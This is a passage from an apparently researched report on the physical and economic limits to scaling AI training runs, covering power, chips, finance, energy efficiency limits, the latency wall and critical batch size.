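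The data limit follows from Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb that recommends about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. A run takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so with D tokens and D/20 parameters, it takes 0.3 × D^2 FLOP. The public web has around 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Images and video might triple the supply, and developers can also reuse data or generate more with AI models. The data limit doesn't depend on where the chips are, and Epoch AI considered it the most uncertain of the four limits.

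Some training steps have to follow one another, so beyond a certain size a run cannot finish in time no matter how many chips the developer adds. Epoch AI estimates that this latency limit is at least 15 times the size of the largest run feasible in 2030.

### How the forecast looks in late 2026

The power forecast now looks cautious. The study forecast that the largest campus would reach between 1 and 5 GW by 2030, and Colossus 2 passed 1 GW four years early. If SpaceXAI used the whole site for a single run at 30% utilisation, it could do about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in nine months. That is twice the bottom of Epoch AI's range for one campus and a tenth of the run it considered feasible for 2030. Meta's Hyperion site, if it opens on schedule in January 2028, could do about a quarter of the 2030 run.

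Total power has also grown faster than expected. Epoch AI's 2024 study predicted that AI data centres in the United States would use about 30 GW in 2030. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the worldwide total at about 30 GW by the end of 2025. Even if only half of that was in the United States, the country was halfway to the forecast with five years to go. OpenAI plans more than 9 GW for its Stargate project alone by 2029, but across several sites.

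Plans are a less reliable guide to capacity than working sites. Allianz reports that developers have delayed or cancelled half of the 12 GW of US data-centre capacity planned for 2026. Stargate had only 0.3 GW in operation in April, although its Abilene site has grown quickly since. The delays have slowed the expansion, but the largest sites have still kept up with the growth Epoch AI expected.

The combined speed of the chips produced each year has grown about 2.5 times a year. This is within the forecast range of 1.9 to 2.9 times implied by Epoch AI's assumptions about the number and speed of new chips. If the total sold keeps growing at that rate from its level at the end of 2025, it will pass 100 million H100-equivalents in autumn 2027.

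The largest developers have been growing faster than the chip supply by taking a bigger share of it. Epoch AI argues that once Anthropic and OpenAI have most of the world's AI chips, their growth will depend much more directly on total production. If production keeps growing at today's rate, their computing power would grow about 2.5 times a year, half the historical rate for training compute. Spreading the chips over more sites would not remove this limit.

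Money has been easier to find than many people expected. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt for data centres and chips that Anthropic will use. Anthropic announced the programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips and lent another $15.2 billion for buildings with 1.43 GW of computing capacity. The buildings are at five sites, the largest with 430 MW, so Anthropic could start on all of them at once without waiting for a single developer to find a very large power connection.

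The chip supplier Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of this protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the unprotected part, which is also repaid last. The companies behind the chip deal hope to use the same arrangement for more than 20 GW by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first limit in the near term.

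The Information, by contrast, describes capital as the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that 1 GW of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, a 5 GW site would cost $250 billion, far more than any of the Anthropic deals. Investment by the five largest cloud companies was also on course to overtake the money their operations bring in by the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends increasingly on borrowing.

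Both views may be right for different periods. Lenders are clearly willing to finance the next few gigawatts, but AI investment is already close to $1 trillion a year. If it grew as fast as the cost of the leading machines has, 1.9 times a year, it would reach $13 trillion in 2030, roughly a tenth of the world economy. That is hard to imagine unless AI is earning comparable sums by then. A shortage of money therefore seems more likely to slow total growth around the end of the decade than to stop the next large site.

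Training runs are not ahead of the forecast. If the largest run had grown fourfold a year since 2024, it would now use about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The largest run on public record used less than half of that, although one outside estimate for Mythos 5 matches the projected figure. To reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, runs would have to grow by a factor of 3.5 to 4.5 each year from now. The sites could support larger runs than developers are known to have done, so a lack of power at one site does not explain why known runs fall short of the projection.

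### Why longer runs do not solve the problem

A developer with too small a machine could simply train for longer. But this helps only up to the limit of about nine months.

That limit arises when a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date and has to choose when to start training. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make a given amount of computation about three times as effective each year, and that chips deliver about 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. Together, these improvements make training about four times as effective per dollar each year. A run that starts T years before the deadline can train for T years, but each dollar spent on it is less effective by a factor of 4.05^T. Its total effective computation is proportional to T × 4.05^(−T), which is highest when T = 1/ln(4.05) years, or about 8.6 months.

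Developers could exceed the nine-month limit by a few months without losing much. With the same formula, a one-year run achieves 94% as much as a nine-month run. An 18-month run achieves only 70%, despite using the machine for twice as long, and a three-month run achieves about 67%.

Epoch AI estimates that the best maximum length for a training run is between 6.1 and 14.2 months. The range is wide largely because progress in algorithms is hard to measure. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the formula would give a maximum of less than six months. So if AI systems speed up AI research, developers will have reason to make their runs shorter and their machines larger. This argument is weaker if developers can add new chips or adopt better methods during a run, and Epoch AI thinks adding chips is possible.

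Once training runs stop getting longer, in about May 2027 by Epoch AI's median estimate, power has to grow much faster. Leading AI chips become about 40% more efficient each year. If computation grows fivefold a year and runs become 1.4 times longer each year, power has to grow about 2.6-fold a year (5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.4)). If run length stays the same, power has to grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4).

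No site has kept up that pace for long. Doubling every ten months means growing 2.3 times a year, which together with better chips would support about 3.2 times as much computation each year. A developer could make up the difference for a while by using more of a large site for one run. After that, it would have to accept slower growth or use several sites.

In 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the largest training run would need between 4 and 16 GW in 2030. The high end assumes that developers respond to the limit on run length by buying more chips, and the forecast does not show that enough power will be available. These figures also depend on chips continuing to become more efficient. If efficiency stopped rising, increasing computation fivefold each year without lengthening runs would require five times as much power each year.

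## How close are chips to the physical limits of computing?

A watt is one joule per second, so dividing a machine's operations per second by its power in watts gives its operations per joule. The chips turn nearly all of this energy into heat. Whether much larger machines are possible depends on how far the energy per operation can still fall.

### Where the energy of an operation goes

A transistor is an electrical switch. Operating it charges or discharges a tiny capacitor, which takes about CV^2 joules, where C is the capacitance and V the supply voltage. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) puts this energy at 30 to 50 attojoules for the best current transistors (1 attojoule is 10^-18 J). Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a total takes thousands of such switches. Charging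 the wires between transistors may take half of a chip's energy or more. Shrinking the transistors reduces this wire energy less, because a millimetre of wire has about the same capacitance as it did 15 years ago.

Fetching numbers from further away takes much more energy. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calculates the energy of a training run by counting the operations and the bytes moved at each level of memory, multiplying each count by the energy per operation or byte, and adding the energy that the chips use even when idle. For 27 training runs on two to eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, its predictions were off by 3.0% on average. The table shows the energy values it used, converted for 16-bit numbers, in picojoules (1 pJ = 10^-12 J).

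| Task on an A100 | Energy |
|---|---|
| One operation in a matrix unit | 0.70 pJ |
| One operation in a general-purpose unit | 13 pJ |
| Fetching a number from memory beside the matrix unit | 25 pJ |
| Fetching a number from the chip's shared cache | 75 pJ |
| Sending a number to a neighbouring chip | 128 pJ |
| Fetching a number from main memory | 210 pJ |

One fetch from main memory uses as much energy as 300 matrix operations. For the newer H100, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses figures of 0.52 pJ per operation and 11.68 pJ per bit read, which raises the ratio to about 360 for a 16-bit fetch. Memory access has improved more slowly than arithmetic.

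Training takes less energy than it otherwise would because matrix multiplication uses each input many times, which reduces how often the chip must read from memory. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n^3 operations on 2n^2 inputs, or n operations per input. If n is 8,192 and an A100 reads each input from main memory only once, the arithmetic takes about 27 times as much energy as the reading. In practice, the chip's fast memory is too small for whole matrices, so the chip works on small tiles and reads many inputs more than once.

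Chips also use energy to prepare each instruction before carrying it out. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2024), gives an example from an older manufacturing process. Fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its inputs took about 30 pJ, 20 times the energy of a simple 16-bit multiply-add. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices uses 110 pJ for arithmetic, with the same overhead. This is one reason AI chips are much more efficient than general-purpose processors.

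Finally, cooling, power conversion and idle equipment multiply a data centre's energy use by 1.1 to 1.5, according to Mamaluy and colleagues.

### What a zettaFLOP/s and a yottaFLOP/s need today

The 10 GW training run that Epoch AI sketched in 2025 would use about 5 × 10^-13 J (0.5 pJ) per 8-bit operation at peak speed, counting the whole machine. A rack of 72 GB200 chips has an 8-bit peak of 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s and draws 132 kW. Epoch AI adds 10% for other computing equipment and then 35% for cooling and power losses, which brings the total to 196 kW per rack. About 51,000 racks fit into 10 GW, with a combined peak of roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, or 2 × 10^12 FLOP per joule.

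At this efficiency, a peak of one zettaFLOP/s takes 0.5 GW. One yottaFLOP/s takes 500 GW, roughly the average output of all the power stations in the United States.

AMD's forecast that a zettaFLOP/s machine will draw half a gigawatt in 2035 is for 64-bit arithmetic, which is why it only matches today's 8-bit figure. The slides of AMD's *Advancing Efficiency* (2023) extend the trend of the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by their efficiency on Linpack, a 64-bit benchmark. Pilz and colleagues cite 6.5 × 10^10 FLOP/J for the most efficient supercomputer of 2023, so AMD is predicting a 33-fold improvement. Also in 2023, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that 500 MW was "probably too much" for one supercomputer, according to IEEE Spectrum's *AMD Eyes Supercomputer Efficiency Gains*, but the five largest AI sites now each use more than that.

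Nvidia's newest chips, called Rubin, are more energy-efficient than those in Epoch AI's sketch. Nvidia specifies 40,000 of them for a 100 MW site, with a combined 8-bit peak of 700 exaFLOP/s. That is an efficiency of 7 × 10^12 FLOP/J, which would cut the power needed for a yottaFLOP/s to about 140 GW.

The Rubin figure may be somewhat too favorable. NVIDIA does not specify whether the 100 MW includes cooling. The 100 MW also leaves only 2,500 W for each chip and its share of everything else, while a Rubin chip alone can draw up to 2,300 W (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin*). The site presumably runs its chips at a lower power setting, which may keep them from reaching their peak speed.

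### Will efficiency keep improving?

Fitting a yottaFLOP/s into 10 GW would require machines 50 times as efficient as the one in Epoch AI's sketch. At the 1.34-fold yearly efficiency gain that Pilz and colleagues measured, this would take about 13 years (ln 50 / ln 1.34). Their uncertainty range of 1.25 to 1.43 gives 11 to 18 years. Starting from Rubin's efficiency, it would take about nine years at the 1.34-fold rate.

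But Rubin also gives a reason to doubt that the trend will last. Its 8-bit speed is about 3.5 times that of the GB200, but its 16-bit speed is only 1.6 times as high. Power per chip rose by roughly the same factor as 16-bit speed, from 1,000–1,400 W to as much as 2,300 W. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the H100 up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J in 16-bit arithmetic. Rubin reaches about 1.7 × 10^12 at full power and at most 2.2 × 10^12 at its more efficient 1,800 W setting. The measured trend, also for 16-bit arithmetic, would have produced a threefold gain in the roughly four years between the two chips.

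Much of the improvement in chips has long come from using shorter numbers. Dally counted a 1,250-fold gain in the efficiency of Nvidia's chips over 12 years, during which the speed of a single chip rose 5,000-fold. Moving from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers accounted for a factor of about 32 in speed, and better manufacturing for only about 3. Rubin's 4-bit training mode is twice as fast as its 8-bit mode, but developers can make the move to 4 bits only once, and there is little room to go lower. Dally expected another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better number formats, sparsity and data movement. Rubin needs a 14-fold gain to reach a yottaFLOP/s in 10 GW, so a tenfold gain would get it most of the way.

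### Removing the heat

An A100 drew 400 W, according to Tom's Hardware, so the heat from a single chip package has risen almost sixfold in about six years. Chu and colleagues describe the changes Nvidia made for Rubin. A two-piece metal lid spreads the heat, and a stiffener keeps the package from warping. Liquid metal conducts the heat from the lid to a cold plate, and a layer of gold keeps the liquid metal from corroding the lid.

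Heat limits how much computing a developer can pack into a small space. It limits the size of the whole machine less, because the developer can use more chips and run each at lower power. This requires longer cables between the chips. Several large companies already run their chips below full power to get more operations per joule.

Removing the heat from a whole site is a large job, but engineers have handled such amounts for decades, since a nuclear plant gives off about 2 GW of waste heat for every gigawatt of electricity. Carrying away 1 GW with water that warms by 10 °C takes about 24 tonnes of water per second, which can circulate in a closed loop. NVIDIA lists an inlet temperature of 45 °C for Rubin racks. Outdoor air is cooler than that almost everywhere, so it can cool the water with little or no refrigeration.

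Better cooling can't make machines much more efficient. In Epoch AI's sketch, cooling and power losses take about a quarter of the total power. Even without them, a machine running at one yottaFLOP/s would need 370 GW.

### Landauer's principle

Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is in the same state either way. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that this loss of information must release heat of at least

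E = kT ln 2

per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.87 × 10^-21 J, as *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) calculates. The 5 × 10^-13 J per operation in Epoch AI's sketch is about 170 million times as much.

Chips cannot become 170 million times as efficient, however, because one operation erases far more than one bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A multiplier contains many such gates, and it overwrites all their results when the next pair of numbers arrives.

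The bits also have to be reliable. Random thermal motion can flip a bit protected by an energy barrier E, with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of only kT ln 2, the probability is one half, so the bit stores nothing. At 30 kT it is about 10^-13, but a zettaFLOP/s machine with 1,000 switches per operation performs 10^24 switches a second, so it would make about 100 billion errors a second.

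At 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules, such errors practically never happen. Mamaluy and colleagues treat this as the practical minimum for digital logic, although they think neural networks could tolerate some errors and use less energy. Today's transistors use about 100 times as much. An operation with 1,000 switches, each using the minimum, would take 4 × 10^-16 J, excluding the wires. That is about 1,200 times less than in Epoch AI's sketch. Landauer's figure for a single bit is therefore a poor guide to how far chips can improve. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) also treats limits of this kind as yardsticks "far beyond current hardware".

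### How much room does present chip technology have?

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, made a more practical estimate. CMOS is the type of transistor circuit in practically all of today's processors. They considered a chip designed purely for efficient 4-bit arithmetic and added the energy for switching its transistors to the energy for charging its wires:

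E = Q × N + C × L × N × V^2

They gave each quantity a range of values that the best possible chip might achieve.

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Q, heat from one transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J |
| N, switches (and wires charged) per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| C, capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads |
| L, average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
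| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The low value of N is based on a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch during each operation. The high value is based on ten times as many transistors, to account for circuitry that controls the calculation, with nearly all of them switching.

The energy used to switch a chip's wires rises with the square of the voltage. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. In theory, a transistor can work at 0.036 volts, but it would then pass only about four times as much current when on as when off, which would cause errors. Ho and colleagues thought that correcting those errors would probably cancel out the energy saved by lowering the voltage.

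If every quantity is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 J per operation. Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations of values from these ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit FLOP/J, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction.

To compare this with an H100, they assumed that the energy used by a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit operation then uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, and the limit is 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit FLOP/J. That is 207 times the efficiency of an H100, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times. If efficiency grew 34% a year from the H100 onwards, it would reach the central estimate around 2040.

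The estimate is optimistic because it includes the short wires of the arithmetic unit but no main memory, network or cooling. With the same squared rule, an 8-bit operation at the limit would take about 8.5 × 10^-16 J. If reading memory still took as much energy as on an H100, the chip would have to use each 8-bit number in about 110,000 operations before the arithmetic took as much energy as the reading. Most of the gain would therefore be lost unless memory also improved enormously.

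In other ways the estimate may be too strict, because Ho and colleagues excluded optical connections, analogue circuits and chips that calculate inside their memory. Mamaluy and colleagues see the most promise in analogue circuits, which could replace the thousands of switches in a multiply-add with a few charge transfers. Such circuits would need transistors designed for a different purpose, and the evidence for them still comes largely from simulations.

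The most fundamental assumption is that a chip loses the energy stored in a transistor whenever it switches. Reversible computing tries to recover that energy. Its circuits keep enough information to undo every step, so they erase nothing and Landauer's minimum does not apply. Ho and colleagues left reversible computing out because it would require a substantial redesign of the hardware. The limit set by the laws of physics is far higher still. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 simple operations per second if all its mass were available as energy. That is more than 10^26 times the rate of a yottaFLOP/s machine, so this limit does not affect any plan to build one.

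### Which machines do these limits rule out?

The table shows the power needed for a given 8-bit peak speed at four levels of efficiency. The last row is Ho and colleagues' central estimate, converted to 8-bit arithmetic, and includes only the power the chips use for arithmetic.

| Efficiency | FLOP/J | 1 zettaFLOP/s | 1 yottaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's sketch (GB200) | 2 × 10^12 | 0.5 GW | 500 GW |
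| Rubin, by NVIDIA's figures | 7 × 10^12 | 0.14 GW | 140 GW |
| Needed for a yottaFLOP/s in 10 GW | 10^14 | 0.01 GW | 10 GW |
| Estimated limit of CMOS | 1.2 × 10^15 | 0.001 GW | 0.9 GW |

No physical limit prevents zettaFLOP/s machines, and sites of that size already exist. A yottaFLOP/s machine built with today's chips would need 140 GW, which no site could get. More efficient CMOS chips could probably make one feasible. Fitting it into 10 GW would require an efficiency about a twelfth of the estimated CMOS limit, so that estimate would have to be one and a half standard deviations too high to rule the machine out. The estimate ignores memory, which may be the harder problem.

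At the estimated limit, a 10 GW site would have a peak of about 12 yottaFLOP/s, or roughly 2 to 60 if the estimate is off by a factor of five. Even at that limit, a machine of 1,000 yottaFLOP/s would need about 850 GW, so present chip technology rules it out for a single site.

Even a site with 12 yottaFLOP/s would not support the historical growth of training compute for long. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year from Grok 4 onward, they would outgrow the site by early 2033, even if each run lasted nine months.

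## How large can a run in step become before moving data stops it?

No law of physics prevents a site from reaching several zettaFLOP/s, but a single run can use that speed only if the chips exchange data fast enough to stay in step. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how large a synchronous run could become before this exchange limited it. An experiment would have needed millions of chips, so they simulated runs of increasing size with a theoretical model based on the known speeds of Nvidia's chips and cables.

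By one estimate, a run that must finish in three months faces two limits. Beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, chips spend more of their time waiting for data, so utilisation falls and each extra chip contributes less. Beyond about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, a limit called the latency wall, the run cannot finish in time however many chips the developer adds.

Grok 4's training run was a fortieth of the size at which utilisation starts to fall. A yottaFLOP/s machine running at 30% utilisation for 100 days would do 10^24 × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10^6 = 2.6 × 10^30 FLOP, which is 130 times the utilisation limit and about a ninth of the latency wall. Whether one run could make good use of such a machine depends on the assumptions behind these limits, some of which already look out of date.

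### Two chains that chips cannot shorten

Layers have to run one after another, and so do training steps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a neural network as a stack of blocks, each with two matrix multiplications in a row. With 100 blocks, the forward pass is a chain of 200 multiplications, and the backward pass follows the same chain in reverse.

Splitting a matrix multiplication across more chips makes it faster, but only down to a minimum time. On an A100, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds even for tiny matrices, because the chip needs time to start and finish the calculation. The chips must then combine their results. Doing this among the eight chips in a server, an operation called an all-reduce, takes about 10 microseconds. A single message over InfiniBand, a fast network that connects AI servers, takes about 1 microsecond. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph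 assumed a total of 9 microseconds for one multiplication and the exchange after it.

Light travels about 200 metres through optical fibre in a microsecond, so chips that exchange data at every layer need to be in the same hall. These delays matter little at today's scale, because a typical multiplication in a large training run takes 1 to 10 milliseconds.

### What each kind of parallelism costs

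The amount of data that chips exchange depends on how the developer divides the work among them. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, a language model trained on 4,096 chips as 64 copies, each with 8 pipeline stages and 8 slices per layer. The table applies the same division to a model with 121 billion parameters, 100 blocks and a batch of 4 million tokens. P is the number of parameters, b the batch size, L the number of blocks, and d the width of the model, which is how many numbers represent each token between blocks (here 12,288).

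| Kind of parallelism | Numbers received per step, all chips together | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 2 × P × (copies − 1) | 15 trillion |
| Tensor | 4 × b × L × d × (slices − 1) | 138 trillion |
| Pipeline | 2 × b × d × (stages − 1) | 0.7 trillion |
| Expert | up to 2 × b × d × (L − 1) | up to 10 trillion |

The last row is for a mixture-of-experts model of the same width that sends each token to one expert per block.

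Tensor parallelism moves about 200 times as much data as pipeline parallelism. Data parallelism is the only method whose data traffic does not grow with the batch, so a larger batch gives the chips more arithmetic to do for each exchange of gradients.

Pipeline parallelism moves little data between chips but can leave them idle while the pipeline fills and drains. If the machine splits its share of the batch into m portions, a simple schedule leaves chips idle for a fraction (stages − 1) / (stages − 1 + m) of the time. With 8 stages and 32 portions, that is 18%. A newer schedule postpones some of the backward calculations to fill these gaps, and can remove the idle time if there are about twice as many portions as stages. But with many stages, the machine must then split its share of the batch into many small portions.

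A developer with many more chips does best to increase several kinds of parallelism together. When a layer has many slices, chips can divide its matrices by both rows and columns, and communication then grows only with the square root of the number of slices. With 16 times as many chips, the developer can double the copies, double the stages and use four times as many slices. Each of the three kinds of communication doubles. The arithmetic in a step stays the same, so communication per operation also doubles.

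### Why utilisation falls

Smaller matrix multiplications need more data per operation because the chip uses each number fewer times. An H100 can do about 300 multiply-adds in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory. With 8-bit numbers, the matrices must be at least about 900 numbers wide to keep the chip from waiting for data.

The links between servers are even slower. A server with eight H100s can do about 20,000 multiply-adds in the time it takes to receive one 16-bit number from the network. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, the server's slice of a layer must be about 26,000 numbers wide for the network to keep up.

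Training a larger model does not solve the problem, even though its matrices are larger. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with twice as many parameters needs twice as many tokens, and so four times as much arithmetic. To finish in the same three months, the developer needs four times as many chips. If the batch size stays the same, each step contains twice as much work, so each chip does half as much work per step as before.

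At 2 × 10^28 FLOP, this rule gives a model of about 13 trillion parameters and a dataset of 260 trillion tokens. With 4 million tokens per batch, the machine has to complete 65 million steps, each in about an eighth of a second.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph placed the utilisation limit where utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. Their simulations gave these results for three generations of Nvidia chips:

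| Chip | All parameters in use | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| A100 (2020) | 3 × 10^28 FLOP | 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
| H100 (2022) | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 7 × 10^28 FLOP |

The H100 has a lower limit than the older A100 because Nvidia increased its arithmetic speed more than the speed of its memory and links. Faster arithmetic can therefore lower the limit if memory and links do not speed up as much.

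Colossus 2, the largest existing site, could do about 7 × 10^27 FLOP in three months if SpaceXAI used all of it for one run at 30% utilisation. That is a third of the H100 limit. A developer with enough money can exceed the limit by using more chips at lower utilisation. When data movement is the bottleneck, utilisation falls roughly with the third or fourth root of the number of chips. With the fourth root, 16 times as many chips would run at half the utilisation and still do eight times as much work.

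### Deriving the latency wall

The latency wall follows from a short calculation:

1. Data passes through two multiplications in each of L blocks, forwards and then backwards, so a step takes at least 4 × L × t_L, where t_L is the minimum time for one multiplication and its exchange. With 100 blocks and 9 microseconds, that is 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, which leaves time for at most 2.2 billion steps.
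3. If each step processes 4 million tokens, the run can process at most 8.8 × 10^15 tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model has 4.4 × 10^14 parameters, or 440 trillion.
5. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the run takes 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N^2, or about 2.3 × 10^31 FLOP.

The first four steps combine into one formula for the number of parameters:

N = (b / L) × t_train / (80 × t_L)

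Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, so their formula for the size of the run gives half this number before conversion to FLOP. Epoch AI's explanation uses 120 blocks instead of 100 and also gives about 2 × 10^31.

The formula does not include the number of chips, so doubling the machine near the wall gives no extra speed. Latency begins to reduce utilisation earlier, at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. Keeping every pipeline stage busy requires many small portions of data, which makes each step take three times as long as the minimum. The size of the run depends on the square of the step time, so this limit is one ninth of the wall.

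The limit falls with the square of the minimum time, so if the true minimum were 18 microseconds instead of 9, the limit would be a quarter as large. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat their figures as estimates that could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude.

Several simplifications in the calculation are optimistic. It assumes that chips never fail and that every expert gets the same number of tokens. It also assumes that each block can run attention, the calculation by which a token draws on earlier tokens, at the same time as its other multiplications, but many models run attention first. If that doubles the length of the chain, the wall falls by a factor of four. Finally, it uses a fixed time for an all-reduce, although some common methods take longer as the number of servers grows.

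A training run large enough to reach the limit set by moving data would also need about 18 times as much text as there is on the public web, so the developer could run out of training data first.

### How large can a batch be?

The limit on the size of a run depends heavily on the batch size. If each step could process ten times as many tokens, the largest possible run would be 100 times larger, but larger batches help only up to a point.

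The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over all possible training text, much as an opinion poll estimates the views of a population. Random errors partly cancel, so the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the batch size. When batches are small, doubling the batch size makes each step almost twice as useful. Once the estimate is accurate, additional tokens are mostly redundant.

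Sam McCandlish and colleagues put this into a formula in 2018. They proposed that a step with batch size b reduces the loss by

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_noise / b)

Here ΔL_max is the improvement from an infinitely large batch, and b_noise measures how much the gradient varies between examples. A batch of size b_noise achieves half the maximum improvement. In this theory, b_noise is the critical batch size.

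McCandlish and colleagues also derived the trade-off between data and time. A run needs a minimum number of tokens, which it approaches with very small batches, and a minimum number of steps, which it approaches with very large ones. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found that the resulting curve fitted their own training runs well, except at very small batch sizes.

| Batch size | Tokens needed | Steps needed |
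|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 1.1 × minimum | 11 × minimum |
| Critical | 2 × minimum | 2 × minimum |
| Ten times critical | 11 × minimum | 1.1 × minimum |

Raising the batch size from the critical size to ten times that makes the run 5.5 times as expensive and saves only 45% of the steps. A developer could afford such an increase to get past the latency wall, but not many times over.

How fast the critical batch size grows matters more for future runs than its present value. McCandlish and colleagues observed that it rises as a model's loss falls. From this, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph inferred that it grows with the sixth root of training compute, so a run with a million times more compute could use batches only ten times larger.

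Bergsma and colleagues tested this by training about 400 models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters. They found that the critical size depends on the amount of training data, and not on the loss or the size of the model:

B_crit = 0.0471 × D^0.462

D is the number of training tokens, and the result is in sequences of 2,048 tokens. The exponent is close to one half, so 100 times as much data allows batches about 8 times as large. An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues found an exponent of 0.47 using quite different methods, so the finding is less likely to be an accident of one set-up. When Epoch AI put Zhang's rule into the theoretical model, utilisation began to fall at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28.

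Another experiment points to slower growth. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took copies of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in training. They trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably increase the loss. This size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens. They could not say whether such a plateau is compatible with the square-root rule.

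They did show that the method of McCandlish and colleagues, which estimates the critical batch size from the noise in the gradients, can give values several orders of magnitude too low. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) likewise recommends the noise formula only for intuition. Even a permanent plateau at 17 million tokens, about four times the 4 million in the original calculation, would raise the latency wall 18-fold.

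The plateau also suggests that a developer should begin with small batches and enlarge them during training. Merrill and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model this way and reached a slightly lower loss in 43% fewer steps. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) reports that batch size changes during training for most recent models, usually in jumps that developers choose by rule of thumb.

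### The wall with today's batches

All these experiments used models far smaller than frontier ones, so DeepSeek's published settings are better evidence of what works at scale. DeepSeek raised the batch from 3,072 to 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens over the first 469 billion tokens of training and then kept it there, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The final batch of 63 million tokens is almost 16 times as large as the 4 million in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's example. This difference alone would raise the wall by a factor of about 250.

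However, DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that such a model needs 20 training tokens per total parameter, but the arithmetic for each token depends only on the parameters in use. The same number of steps therefore does about 18 times less arithmetic (671/37). The assumption fits V3 well, since it trained on 22 tokens per total parameter. The net gain is 250/18, or about 14, which moves the wall to about 3 × 10^32 FLOP.

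*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million tokens. The table repeats the calculation for both models, first with 100 blocks and then with their actual 61 layers.

| | Original example | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size (tokens) | 4 million | 63 million | 94 million |
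| Total parameters ÷ parameters in use | 1 | 18 | 33 |
| Wall with 100 blocks (FLOP) | 2 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^32 | 4 × 10^32 |
| Wall with 61 layers (FLOP) | – | 8 × 10^32 | 10^33 |

DeepSeek's runs are far from these limits. V4-Pro needed roughly 350,000 steps, so a three-month run would have allowed over 20 seconds per step, about 10,000 times the minimum step time for 61 layers.

The company has since gone a little further. It trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens with a batch of 100.6 million throughout, and reported no instability (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026)).

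Such large batches work partly because of the mixture-of-experts design. If a router sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, the average expert processes only about 3% of the batch. A very large batch therefore mainly strains the parts of the model that every token passes through, as Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*.

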